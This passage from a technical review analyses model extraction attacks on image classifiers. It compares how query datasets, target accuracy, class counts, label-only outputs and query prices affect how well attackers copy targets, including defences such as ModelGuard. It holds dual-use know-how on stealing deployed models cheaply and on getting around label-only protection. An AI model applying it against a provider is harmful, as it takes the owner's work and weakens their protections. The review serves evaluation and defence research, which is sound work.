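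Splitting the test images by whether the target is right shows where the pattern comes from. Suppose that there are N test images, and let a be the target's accuracy. The target is right on a·N images, and the copy agrees with it on a share c of them, which gives a·c·N matches. The target is wrong on the other (1 − a)·N images, and the copy repeats the same wrong label on a share w, which gives (1 − a)·w·N matches. Adding the two and dividing by N gives:

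fidelity = a·c + (1 − a)·w

For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a is 93.61%, c is 98.44% and w is 21.13%:

0.9361 × 0.9844 + 0.0639 × 0.2113 = 0.9215 + 0.0135 = 0.9350

The copy matched nearly all of the target's correct answers but only about a fifth of its mistakes, so fidelity tends to rise with the target's accuracy. If both match rates stayed the same, one extra percentage point of target accuracy would raise fidelity by the difference between them, or about 0.77 points.

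Raising the target's accuracy to 97.14% in this way gives a fidelity of 96.2%, close to the pretrained target's measured 96.84%. Target accuracy therefore accounts for most of the rise in fidelity between the two ResNet-34 targets. The rest comes from the copy repeating 51.40% of the pretrained target's mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect it did so because both networks started from ImageNet weights.

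They also describe the target's accuracy as a limit on fidelity. The formula contains no such limit, since a perfect copy has c = w = 1 and a fidelity of 100% whatever the value of a. Fidelity exceeds the target's accuracy whenever

(1 − a)·w > a·(1 − c)

that is, whenever the copy repeats more of the target's mistakes than it misses of its correct answers. In the worked example, the copy repeated mistakes on 1.35% of the test images and missed correct answers on 1.46%, so fidelity stayed just under the target's accuracy. When a ResNet-34 copied SimpleNet, the figures were 1.60% and 1.41%. Fidelity came to 91.95%, above the target's 91.76%, a difference of 19 images out of 10,000.

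In two other experiments, the copy's fidelity also exceeded the target's accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues list a result by Pape and colleagues with 94.09% fidelity to a CIFAR-10 target that was 93.70% accurate. On SVHN, the copy by Jagielski and colleagues described earlier had 97.61% fidelity to a target that was 97.36% accurate. The difference was less than half a point in all three cases, so fidelity has a strong tendency to stay below the target's accuracy but can exceed it.

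The attacker's choice of images may explain part of the tendency. A network usually labels its own training images almost perfectly, so an attacker who sends those images sees few mistakes to imitate. The results with CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, fit this explanation. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries, a ResNet-18 copy repeated about 30% of the mistakes of the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch. With 45,000 CINIC-10 queries, it repeated about 43%, although its agreement on the target's correct answers fell from 98% to 93%.

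The formula holds for any dataset, but these values of c and w come only from CIFAR-10 classifiers. They may not apply to a target like the Diabetic5 model, which was wrong on 42% of its test images. The copy's behaviour on the images the target gets wrong would make up a much larger part of its fidelity in that case.

### Separating the possible causes

Image size explains little of the variation in attack success. SVHN and CIFAR-10 images are the same size, but the two datasets gave very different results. Orekondy and colleagues trained on 224×224 crops, which have 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and still recovered most of the target's accuracy. Large images evidently do not greatly hinder an attacker who has real photographs and a pretrained network.

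The copy's architecture matters more, but its effect depends on the data. On Caltech256, Orekondy and colleagues found that more complex networks made better copies, whether the target was a ResNet-34 or the older VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that replacing the copy's ResNet-18 with a larger network, WRN-50, reduced its accuracy by an average of 5.8% on SVHN, 29.0% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on CIFAR-100.

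The amount of data the attacker has may explain why these findings seem to conflict. With 1,000 queries against the CIFAR-10 target trained from scratch, Oliynyk and colleagues got 82.3% accuracy from a ResNet-18 copy and 79.4% from a ResNet-34 copy. With 45,000 queries, the ResNet-34 did better, reaching 96.7% against the ResNet-18's 95.3%. They advise choosing the copy's architecture to suit the attacker's data, whatever the size of the target. An experimenter who uses one copy architecture for every dataset may therefore conclude that a target resists extraction when the architecture is poorly suited to the data.

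Pretraining is harder to separate from the dataset, because researchers usually start from ImageNet weights for photograph collections and often train from scratch on small images. Its effect can be large. With 1,000 queries to the same CIFAR-10 target, the SimpleNet copy without pretraining reached 50.4%, and the pretrained ResNet-18 copy reached 82.3%. The architectures also differ, but SimpleNet can reach more than 91% on this task with the full training set, so a lack of capacity can't explain most of the gap.

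Pretraining may also help explain why the two studies disagree about accurate targets. When Oliynyk and colleagues queried the targets with CIFAR-10 images, their pretrained copies had their highest fidelity to the most accurate target, while the SimpleNet copy, which was not pretrained, had its lowest. With 45,000 generated images, a pretrained ResNet-18 copy also had its lowest fidelity to that target, at 74% compared with 77 to 79% for the other two. The SimpleNet copy's fidelity fell much further, from about 68% to 51%. Zhang and colleagues, who found accurate targets harder to copy, also trained their copies without ImageNet weights. However, three targets are too few to establish whether pretraining explains the disagreement.

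The remaining explanation is the difficulty of the task itself. The comparison of SVHN with CIFAR-10 is the best evidence that difficulty matters, since the number of classes, the image size and the architectures were the same and the targets' accuracies differed by less than a percentage point. But a task that is hard to learn from a target's outputs may be just as hard to learn from ordinary labels, in which case the low score is weak evidence about extraction itself.

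To tell the two apart, an evaluator can train the copy's architecture on the same images with their true labels, as a control, and compare the results. Orekondy and colleagues did this with the training images of their four targets. The two kinds of training gave similar accuracy on three of the datasets. On Diabetic5, the hardest of the four, the copy learned better from the target's probabilities than from the clinicians' grades.

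## How the attacker's query data changes the result

An extraction benchmark consists of a target dataset and a query dataset, and replacing only the query dataset can greatly change the result. In a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues, an attacker who sent 8,000 CIFAR-10 images to a CIFAR-10 classifier got a copy with 58.95% accuracy. With 8,000 images of unrelated subjects, the copy's accuracy was 31.21%. Oliynyk and colleagues list both results in their comparison of earlier attacks.

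The effect is hard to see in much of the literature because the number of queries changes along with the images. In a 2018 attack by Correia-Silva and colleagues, 269,000 images from the target's problem domain produced a copy with 90.0% accuracy, while 3.4 million unrelated images produced one with 94.0%. The researchers concluded that random photographs are enough for an effective attack. But the unrelated set was almost 13 times as large, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of image is more useful per query.

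### Three sources of images for one target

Oliynyk and colleagues kept the number of queries fixed and changed only the images. Their attacker queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with images from the CIFAR-10 training set, CINIC-10 (a larger dataset with the same ten classes) or Stable Diffusion, and received only labels. The table gives the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-18 copy on the CIFAR-10 test set. The target was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, which had 93.61% accuracy.

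| Queries | CIFAR-10 images | CINIC-10 images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.3% | 71.3% | 66.1% |
| 5,000 | 89.1% | 82.2% | 69.4% |
| 10,000 | 92.0% | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| 20,000 | 93.4% | 87.3% | 76.3% |
| 45,000 | 95.3% | 89.4% | 77.1% |

An attacker using CINIC-10 images needed 5,000 queries to make a copy as accurate as one made with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and 45,000 queries to match one made with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Even 45,000 of the generated images gave a less accurate copy than 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

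Pretraining partly offset the weakness of the generated images. With 1,000 queries, the pretrained ResNet-18 copy lost 16 percentage points when the attacker switched from CIFAR-10 to generated images. The SimpleNet copy, which started from random weights, fell 26 points, from 50.4% to 24.4%.

The source of the images also changed which target looked easiest to copy. With 45,000 generated images, the most accurate target was the hardest for a ResNet-18 copy to match. With 45,000 CINIC-10 images, the same target produced the most accurate of the three copies, at 91.4%. A researcher who used only one query dataset could therefore conclude that more accurate models are either easier or harder to copy, depending on the dataset.

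The CINIC-10 column is harder to interpret because CINIC-10 includes all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, along with 210,000 ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size. A random draw of 45,000 would contain about 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and Oliynyk and colleagues do not discuss the shared images. The overlap may not have helped much, though, because 10,000 CIFAR-10 images alone gave 92.0% in the same experiment, more than the 45,000 CINIC-10 images gave.

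### Why attackers misjudge their own copies

A real attacker has no access to the target's test set, so to estimate how good the copy is, the attacker must hold back some query images and check how often the copy and the target agree on them. Oliynyk and colleagues held back 5,000 images from each source and compared each estimate with the copy's true fidelity on the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Query images | Number of queries | Attacker's estimate of fidelity | Fidelity on the CIFAR-10 test set |
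|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 67.7% | 71.5% |
| CINIC-10 | 45,000 | 77.9% | 89.6% |
| Generated | 1,000 | 91.2% | 66.3% |
| Generated | 45,000 | 92.9% | 77.3% |

The attacker's estimate depends on both how good the copy is and how hard the held-back images are. CINIC-10 images are more varied than CIFAR-10 images, so the copy and the target disagreed on them more often, and the attacker underestimated the copy by almost 12 points. The generated images were mostly clear, typical examples that any reasonable classifiers would agree on, so the attacker overestimated the copy by almost 16 points.

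The error also affects how the attack proceeds. With generated images, the attacker's estimate rose by less than two points between 1,000 and 45,000 queries, while true fidelity rose by 11 points. An attacker who trusted the estimate might stop at 1,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues also used the held-back images to choose training settings, as a real attacker would, so images that are too easy may also lead to poor settings.

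Oliynyk and colleagues also conclude that attackers do better with images harder than the target's own than with easier ones. The evidence is thin because it comes from only one harder source and one easier source, which also differ in whether they contain real photographs. They say the claim needs more study for images of unrelated subjects.

### When the query pool resembles the target's data

An attack can appear to work with unrelated images when the images are closely related to the classifier's training data. Attackers often use CIFAR-100 to query CIFAR-10 classifiers. The two datasets share no classes, but both come from the same collection of tiny web images, and the buses and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 resemble the trucks in CIFAR-10. ImageNet resembles some photograph datasets much more than others, and its categories cover 42% of the classes in Caltech256 but only 1% of those in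 CUB200.

Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, in *Army of Thieves* (2024), sent ImageNet photographs to four target models and kept the rest of the attack the same. The attacker had 30,000 queries and saw only the target's predicted labels. In the paper's attack, five different pretrained networks learn from these labels and vote on the final prediction. The attacker uses new queries on images where the five networks disagree or their combined prediction is uncertain. For each target, the table compares the copy made by the best version of this attack with a copy trained on random ImageNet images.

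| Target dataset | Target accuracy | Copy, random images | Share recovered | Best five-network attack | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 75.6% | 82% | 83.1% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.4% | 43.0% | 70% | 50.1% | 82% |
| Caltech256 | 78.4% | 59.0% | 75% | 68.2% | 87% |
| CUB200 | 77.1% | 33.8% | 44% | 45.9% | 59% |

Caltech256 and CUB200 have similar numbers of classes, and the two targets were about equally accurate, but the attacker recovered far more of the Caltech256 model. Caltech256's greater overlap with ImageNet would explain this. A bird classifier has to label a photograph of a chair or a bridge as some bird, and the attacker learns little from that label about how the classifier separates two kinds of sparrow. Jindal and colleagues offer another explanation, that bird species differ only in small details. The experiment can't distinguish between these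 explanations, because CUB200 has finer classes and also overlaps less with ImageNet.

The overlap seems to matter more when the target returns only labels. The shares recovered on Caltech256 and CUB200 were 7 points apart in the Knockoff Nets experiment, where the attacker received full probabilities, and 31 points apart in the random-image test by Jindal and colleagues, where the attacker received only labels. The two experiments also used different numbers of queries, so the missing probabilities may not account for all of the change.

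Selecting queries from a poorly matched pool did not reliably make the copy more accurate. ActiveThief, an earlier attack, can choose the images for which the copy's predictions are least certain. In tests by Jindal and colleagues, this gave lower accuracy than random choice on all four targets. The best version of their own method beat random choice on every target, but another version did slightly worse than random choice on CUB200. Their method also used five networks instead of one, so selection accounts for only part of the gains.

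Overlap can also come from the data used to pretrain the copy. Oliynyk and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which this data included some of the target's training images, so the attacker in effect had access to part of the secret dataset before sending a query. Similarly, the distributors of CUB200 warn that some of its photographs also appear in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the test images.

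### Attackers who hold some of the training data

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, asked how much of an attack's success comes from the images the attacker already has. They gave the attacker only a random share of the target's training images. The target was the CIFAR-10 classifier that Truong and colleagues had used, which had 95.54% accuracy. The copy reached 79.21% accuracy with 10% of the training images (5,000) and 92.09% with half of them.

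In the next experiment, the attacker added random noise, SVHN house numbers or CIFAR-100 images until it had as many images as the training set. These extra queries improved accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training data, and by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of it.

They also compared targets that return probabilities with targets that return only labels:

| Training images held | Other images | Copy's accuracy, labels only | Copy's accuracy, probabilities |
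|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Random noise | 26.43% | 47.24% |
| 1% | SVHN | 68.14% | 75.33% |
| 10% | Random noise | 81.31% | 82.56% |

Access to probabilities gained an attacker almost 21 points when it had few training images and a pool of noise, but about one point when it had ten times as many training images. A comparison of attacks with and without probabilities therefore depends heavily on the query data, and so does any estimate of what a provider gains by hiding probabilities.

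Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to the target's kind of data matters more than any other factor and that images from elsewhere add little. Their SVHN result doesn't fit well with the second claim. An attacker with 500 CIFAR-10 images and about 49,500 pictures of house numbers reached 75.33%, within four points of an attacker with only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers nearly made up for the 4,500 missing images, even though they show no animals or vehicles. Shafran and colleagues explain that a network's answers to unfamiliar images can reveal how it treats familiar ones, and the gains shrank when they altered the target's answers to unfamiliar images.

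Shafran and colleagues repeated the tests on Indoor67, CUB200 and Caltech256 in their appendix and found the same pattern. They used the target models from Knockoff Nets, a pretrained ResNet-34 as the copy, and ImageNet as the extra query pool. An attacker with more than half of the training images could usually copy the target almost fully, and one with few training images gained a lot from the ImageNet queries. The gains were largest on Indoor67 and Caltech256. Shafran and colleagues suspect that ImageNet resembles these two datasets more closely than it resembles CUB200, but they did not measure this.

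The amount of training data an attacker needs also varies with the task. On SVHN, 5% of the training images were enough to copy the model successfully. Shafran and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on attackers with between 0 and 5% of the training data, because the differences between attack methods are hard to see when attackers have more.

### Is the target only a labelling service?

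Shafran and colleagues then trained the same copies on the images' true labels. The copies were nearly as accurate with these labels as with the target's top class or its full probabilities. With 30% of the training data, the copies also learned at about the same speed in all three cases. They infer that the target contributes little beyond labels for images the attacker already has. If so, the attacker could get an equally good model by paying people to label the images, and the copy's accuracy overstates how much was stolen from the target.

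The appendix gives the same result for the three photograph datasets, and it agrees with the control by Orekondy and colleagues on all their targets except Diabetic5. But the experiment's design makes this result likely, because the attacker queried the target with the target's own training images. A network usually gives those images almost exactly the labels it learned, with very high confidence, so the target's top class, its probabilities and the true label carry nearly the same information. A fairer test would use new images of the same kind, on which the target makes mistakes and spreads its probabilities more widely.

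**The price of a label.** Shafran and colleagues compare costs with a simple inequality. Let n be the number of images the owner labelled, p the price of each label and c the cost of collecting each image, and let n_a, p_a and c_a be the same quantities for the attacker. The attack saves money if

n · (p + c) > n_a · (p_a + c_a)

By one estimate, labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with Amazon's labelling service costs $2,400, or four cents each, assuming the images themselves are free. A data-free attack with 20 million queries then saves money only if each query costs less than $2,400 / 20,000,000 = $0.00012. An attacker who holds 3,000 training images and sends only those could pay up to $0.80 per query for the same $2,400.

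The second threshold is misleading, because 3,000 images do not give a copy as good as the target. Even 5,000 gave only 79.21%. The attacker's real alternative is to pay people to label the same 3,000 images, which would cost $120, so querying the target saves money only if each query costs less than four cents. Oliynyk and colleagues put the usual commercial price in 2023 at around a tenth of a cent per query for the first million, so 3,000 labels would cost about $3.

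At these prices, the attacker may well be using the target only as a labelling service, but one that costs about a fortieth as much as human labellers. The cost argument is much stronger against data-free attacks. Twenty million queries at a tenth of a cent each cost $20,000, more than eight times the price of labelling CIFAR-10 by hand, although volume discounts would lower the bill. Oliynyk and colleagues cite another data-free attack, whose creators estimated its cost on Amazon's service at $360,000.

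**Labels that need an expert.** Shafran and colleagues make an exception for tasks such as medical imaging, where labels are expensive. The Diabetic5 result supports them, since that copy learned better from the target's probabilities than from the clinicians' grades. But the attacker still needs suitable images. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes an attack on a classifier for PathMNIST, which contains small microscope images of tissue in nine classes. The queries came from TinyImageNet200, a set of everyday photographs, and TissueMNIST, a different set of microscope images. The copies reached 37.06% accuracy with probabilities and 40.15% with labels, well above the 11% expected from guessing but far too low for medical use. Expensive labels therefore make such a target worth attacking mainly for someone who already has unlabelled scans.

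**Targets with better training data.** In the experiments by Shafran and colleagues, the target provided no information beyond what the true labels contained. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a model trained on a billion Instagram images, private data that no attacker could collect. Such a target gives the attacker more than a way to label images, although the copy scored only 1.3 points higher than a model trained on the public labels.

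Shafran and colleagues measured only accuracy, but some attackers want fidelity, meaning a copy that also reproduces the target's mistakes. True labels contain no information about those mistakes. This matters little when the target is rarely wrong, but it matters a lot for a target like the Diabetic5 model, which was wrong on 42% of its test images.

A copy that agrees closely with the target on ordinary test images may still be a poor basis for adversarial examples. Jindal and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that used ResNet-34. Their EfficientNet copy agreed with the target on 87.1% of test images, compared with 75.3% for a ResNet-34 copy. But only 54.8% of the adversarial examples made on the EfficientNet copy also fooled the target, compared with 97.6% for the ResNet-34 copy. The comparison lacks a control ResNet-34 trained on true labels, which would show how much of the 97.6%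 came from the target's answers and how much from the shared architecture.

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* gives another reason to be cautious about fidelity. Instead of training one copy, it computed a set of almost equally good copies for targets that handled tables, medical images and text. Copies with similar fidelity still differed considerably in other respects, including how fairly they treated different groups of people. The paper's explanation is that queries reveal only part of the target's behaviour, so many different copies can match it about equally well.

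Shafran and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot reduce both data and queries unless the substitute images are informative about the target's task. Image generators have since made informative substitutes easy to get for some tasks. The attack by Oliynyk and colleagues mentioned earlier, which picked its 10,000 queries from 45,000 generated images, reached 78.5% accuracy, close to the 79.21% that Shafran and colleagues got from 5,000 real training images. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the copies started from different weights. At a tenth of a cent per query, the attack would cost about $10.

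This attacker still has to know what the target classifies. Oliynyk and colleagues wrote text prompts from the class names and adjusted them by hand. For example, they listed about 30 kinds of bird because the prompt "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour. Writing such prompts is easy for classes such as frogs and lorries but much harder for grades of eye disease.

The labelling argument also applies to images generated from prompts, because an attacker who asks for a picture of a swan already knows that the right label is "bird". The target gave the expected class to 91.4% of the held-back generated images, so the attacker could have written most of its labels without querying it. Training a copy on the labels implied by the prompts would show what the target added, but Oliynyk and colleagues report no such control.

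*Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) describes a more direct case of theft. Its attack chooses the first queries using knowledge computed beforehand from an unlabelled pool, then relies increasingly on the target's answers. Against a commercial service that recognises sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, it reached 95.1% fidelity for $2.16. At that price, it hardly matters whether the target served only as a labelling service, because few people would label such images for so little.

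### Measuring and removing overlap

The simplest way to measure overlap is to count shared categories, as Orekondy and colleagues did. The count is easy to reproduce, but it misses similar-looking images with different labels, such as trucks in CIFAR-10 and buses in CIFAR-100.

Shafran and colleagues tried a measure based on the target's confidence. They treated an image as belonging to the target's distribution if its highest probability was above 90%, then counted how many random-noise images passed. For the CIFAR-10 target, 59% did. They repeated the test after making the target less confident by raising its temperature T, a number that divides each logit z_k before the network turns logits into probabilities:

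p_k = e^(z_k / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

Raising T from 1 to 2 cut the share of noise images that passed from 59% to 0.00001%. The images and their top classes stayed the same, so the measure reflects the target's confidence more than overlap. The share of genuine CIFAR-10 images that failed also rose, from 4.7% to 15.9%.

An evaluator can also compare the images themselves. They can pass both datasets through a pretrained network, take each image's feature vector from before the final layer, and use these vectors to find the nearest query image for every target image. Very small distances suggest duplicates or near-duplicates, and the spread of distances gives a rough measure of how similar the datasets are. The distances depend on the network, so the evaluator should use the same one for every pair of datasets.

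Duplicates of test images should first be removed from the query data, because a copied model trained on them gets an inflated score. CINIC-10, for example, includes the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so an attacker who drew 45,000 queries at random from the whole dataset would send the target about 1,700 of them.

An evaluator can estimate how much an attack depends on related categories by removing them from the query pool and measuring how far the copy's accuracy falls. To test an attack on a Caltech256 model, the evaluator can delete every ImageNet category that matches a Caltech256 class, refill the pool with other ImageNet images and repeat the attack with the same number of queries. Deleting categories also makes the pool less varied, so a second run should delete the same number of unrelated categories for comparison. The copy also needs new starting weights, because a network pretrained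 on all of ImageNet has already learned from the deleted images.

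## Why the number of classes matters

The number of classes affects how much an attacker can learn from each answer and how many answers the attacker gets for each class. With k classes, a label carries at most log₂ k bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A full list of probabilities contains k − 1 free numbers, because the probabilities add up to one and the last can be worked out from the others. Going from 2 classes to 256 therefore raises the maximum information in a label from 1 bit to 8, and the number of free numbers in a full list from 1 to 255.

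In *Subclass Distillation*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020) describe the same relation for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The information in the labels grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, but the information about how the larger model generalises grows in proportion to the number itself. They add that for this to hold, the small model must learn from logits or from probabilities at a high temperature. At ordinary temperatures, most of the k − 1 numbers are so close to zero that they barely affect training. In *Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation*, Loo, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2024) also note that distillation helps less on tasks with two or a few classes.

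### How far 50,000 queries go

Many experiments give the attacker 50,000 queries regardless of the target. The table shows how many queries per class that budget allows and how much information the answers could supply for each class.

| Target dataset | Classes | Queries per class | Label information per class, at most | Free numbers per class from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 16,600 bits | 45,000 |
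| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 3,300 bits | 49,500 |
| CUB200 | 200 | 250 | 1,900 bits | 49,750 |
| Caltech256 | 256 | about 195 | 1,600 bits | 49,800 |

For a fixed number of queries, going from 10 to 256 classes more than doubles the information in each label, but each class gets about 26 times fewer labels. The number of independent probability values per class hardly changes. By this count, losing access to the probabilities should hurt an attacker more on tasks with many classes. The count is crude, however, because it treats a near-zero probability as being as informative as a large one.

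Real queries are also spread unevenly across the classes, because the target model assigns each image's label. Suppose half of a bird classifier's answers name the same ten species. Those species get 2,500 queries each, the other 190 get about 132 each, and the maximum average information per label falls from 7.6 to 6.4 bits.

Labels alone may be enough when each class has thousands of examples, because ordinary training uses nothing else. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the label-only copy that Oliynyk and colleagues trained was more accurate than its target. A label shows only which side of a boundary an image is on, while probabilities of 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog also show that the image is close to the boundary. With 5,000 images in each of ten classes, enough images lie on either side of each boundary to locate it without probabilities. With 195 images in each of 256 classes, few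 lie near any one boundary, and there are many more boundaries to find. Ten classes form 45 pairs, while 256 form 32,640, although most of those pairs look so different that a copy can separate them easily.

A copy trained on probabilities can even learn to recognise a class that never appears among the labels. In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021), the attacker queried a Fashion-MNIST classifier with Fashion-MNIST images but left out some classes. In a stricter version, the attacker also left out every image to which the target gave more than 10% confidence in a missing class. With ten classes, the top probability is always at least 10%, so the missing classes would almost never have appeared as labels. The copy trained on probabilities still classified the missing classes with high precision (most of the images it assigned to them belonged there), though it seemed to assign images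 to them less readily than to the other classes. On tasks with hundreds of classes, a random set of queries may leave some classes with very few labels, and probabilities could help in the same way.

The similarity of the classes matters even when there are only two of them. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024) compares training on probabilities with training on labels for a two-class task. Networks trained on probabilities need fewer neurons, and the advantage is greatest when the margin between the classes is narrow. The theorem assumes that the probabilities come from an idealised, infinitely wide network, and its result concerns the number of neurons rather than the number of queries. It still gives a reason to expect that probabilities help more when the two classes are similar, such as two species of sparrow, than when they are very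 different.

### The ModelGuard experiments

In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested a defence that alters the probabilities a target model returns. For comparison, they also attacked each target when it had no defence and when it returned only labels. Their four target datasets had between 10 and 256 classes.

| Target dataset | Network for target and copy | Target accuracy | Query pool |
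|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16-BN | 93.70% | TinyImageNet200 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16-BN | 75.11% | TinyImageNet200 |
| CUB200 | ResNet50 | 82.19% | ImageNet |
| Caltech256 | ResNet50 | 85.67% | ImageNet |

TinyImageNet200 contains small versions of photographs from 200 ImageNet categories. All targets and copies started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the attacker knew the target's architecture. In the basic attack, a random version of KnockoffNet, the attacker sent 50,000 images from the pool to the target and trained a copy on the outputs for 30 epochs.

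Tang and colleagues also trained every target to give equal probabilities to all classes on unrelated images, because one of the rival defences required it. These images were house numbers for the two CIFAR targets and indoor scenes for the two photograph targets. This training may have made probabilities more valuable relative to labels. When a target gives nearly equal probabilities for an unfamiliar image, the top class is almost arbitrary, but the small differences between the probabilities may still be informative.

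The table shows the accuracy of the copies from the basic attack.

| Target dataset | Copy, probabilities | Copy, labels only | Loss in percentage points | Loss relative to the copy with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.32% | 83.51% | 3.81 | 4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.96% | 55.54% | 10.42 | 16% |
| CUB200 | 71.28% | 49.10% | 22.18 | 31% |
| Caltech256 | 83.00% | 72.47% | 10.53 | 13% |

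A better label-only attack narrows all four gaps. In the "smoothing" attack, the attacker queries three randomly cropped and flipped versions of each image and averages the answers. If the target labels two versions "sparrow" and one "wren", the average is 0.67 for sparrow and 0.33 for wren, which restores some of the information that a single label hides. The copies reached 86.16% on CIFAR-10, 61.19% on CIFAR-100, 53.33% on CUB200 and 75.81% on Caltech256. These scores are 1.70, 4.77, 17.95 and 7.19 points below those of the strongest attack that used probabilities. Part of the improvement comes from the extra queries, since the attacker needs three answers per image.

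### Synthetic queries from 1,000 seeds

Tang and colleagues also tested an attacker with only 1,000 real images. The attack, JBDA-TR, is a variant of Jacobian-based augmentation. It alters images to raise the copy's score for a randomly chosen class and continues until the attacker has about 50,000 queries.

| Target dataset | Seeds per class | Copy, probabilities | Copy, labels only | Loss in percentage points |
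|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 75.50% | 62.55% | 12.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 40.52% | 22.57% | 17.95 |
| CUB200 | 5 | 28.48% | 11.48% | 17.00 |
| Caltech256 | about 4 | 63.16% | 29.86% | 33.30 |

The seeds-per-class column is 1,000 divided by the number of classes. Tang and colleagues label the Caltech256 run as using ImageNet for its query pool in their instructions for rerunning the experiments, so the seeds were probably random ImageNet photographs rather than four pictures of each Caltech256 class.

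Caltech256 had the fewest seeds per class, but its copy was the second most accurate when the attacker saw probabilities. When the attacker saw only labels, the Caltech256 copy's accuracy fell by the most percentage points, whereas with natural images the CUB200 copy's had fallen the most. However, the CUB200 copy was much less accurate to begin with, and it lost a slightly larger share of its accuracy than the Caltech256 copy did (60% compared with 53%).

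The number of seeds per class also doesn't explain large differences in results on the same dataset. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues ran a similar random-target attack on a CIFAR-100 classifier with ten seeds per class, taken from the CIFAR-100 test set. Their copy reached only 18.78% accuracy with probabilities, less than half what Tang and colleagues report. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues apparently trained their CIFAR models from random weights, which may account for much of the difference, although the networks also differed.

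Attackers with no real images face another difficulty when there are many classes, because their generator has to find images that the target assigns to each one. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) notes that DFMS, an earlier label-only attack, has difficulty as the number of classes grows. The paper's own attack can start without being given the number of classes, and adds an output to the copy whenever the target returns a new label. It reached 74.95% on CIFAR-10 this way, about the same as when the number was given in advance. Discovering 100 or 200 classes this way may take many more queries.

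### Does the class count explain the pattern?

Tang and colleagues found that none of the defences they tested made much difference on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to "the small number of classes", which lets an attacker copy the target from labels alone. Their results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fit this explanation well. The two targets had the same network, image size, query pool, budget and total number of training images, but the loss from switching to labels was 3.81 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.42 points on CIFAR-100.

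Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also found a larger loss with more classes, using ResNet-18 networks and 50,000 TinyImageNet queries. Without probabilities, the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copy fell by 7.57 points, from 78.86% to 71.29%, and that of the CIFAR-100 copy fell by 27.48 points, from 60.36% to 32.88%. But their loss on CIFAR-100 was more than two and a half times the loss that Tang and colleagues measured with the same target dataset, query pool and budget. The number of classes may therefore affect the size of the loss, but other factors do too.

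The two photograph datasets contradict the explanation. Caltech256 has 56 more classes than CUB200 and received fewer queries per class, but it lost only about half as much accuracy. The networks, starting weights, query pool, budget and training settings were identical for both, and the targets' accuracies differed by only 3.5 points. Caltech256's loss was also within 0.11 points of the loss for CIFAR-100, which has far fewer classes. That difference equals seven of the 6,400 photographs in the Caltech256 test set.

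CUB200 was harder to copy than Caltech256 even when the attacker received full probabilities. In a separate experiment by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, the attacker used 50,000 ImageNet queries to copy a target model trained on each dataset. The Caltech256 copy reached 72.2% accuracy, which was 94% of its target's 77.2%. The CUB200 copy reached 59.3%, which was 80% of its target's 73.7%.

### What else differs between the targets

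Zhang and colleagues call CUB200 fine-grained, because all its classes are birds, and ImageNet coarse-grained. Like ImageNet, Caltech256 covers varied subjects. The theoretical result on narrow margins suggests that probabilities help more when classes are similar, as they are in CUB200. Class similarity is therefore a plausible reason for the larger loss on CUB200, but not the only one.

ImageNet's classes overlap much more with Caltech256's than with the bird classifier's, which could produce the same pattern in two ways. A Caltech256 target probably gives more informative labels for ImageNet queries than a bird classifier does. The copy also starts from ImageNet weights, so it has already learned to recognise categories similar to Caltech256's and needs less information from the target. A different query pool would remove only the first advantage.

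The losses match the number of the target's training images per class better than they match the number of classes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, CIFAR-100 has 500, Caltech256 about 91 and CUB200 about 30. The losses from the basic attack increase in exactly this order, and so do the losses measured against the smoothing attack. This is limited evidence, since four datasets can be ranked in only 24 ways and trying several explanations may easily turn up one that fits. It's also unclear why the target's training data should matter so much when the attacker never sees it. A target trained on few images per class might give less reliable labels for unfamiliar images, but the experiments don't test this.

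Target accuracy alone can't explain the pattern. The CUB200 target was more accurate than the CIFAR-100 target (82.19% compared with 75.11%), but its copy lost twice as much. CUB200 and Caltech256 had the same network and image size, so neither factor can explain the difference between them. Comparing the CIFAR datasets with the photograph datasets is harder, because Tang and colleagues changed the network, image size, query pool and some training settings together.

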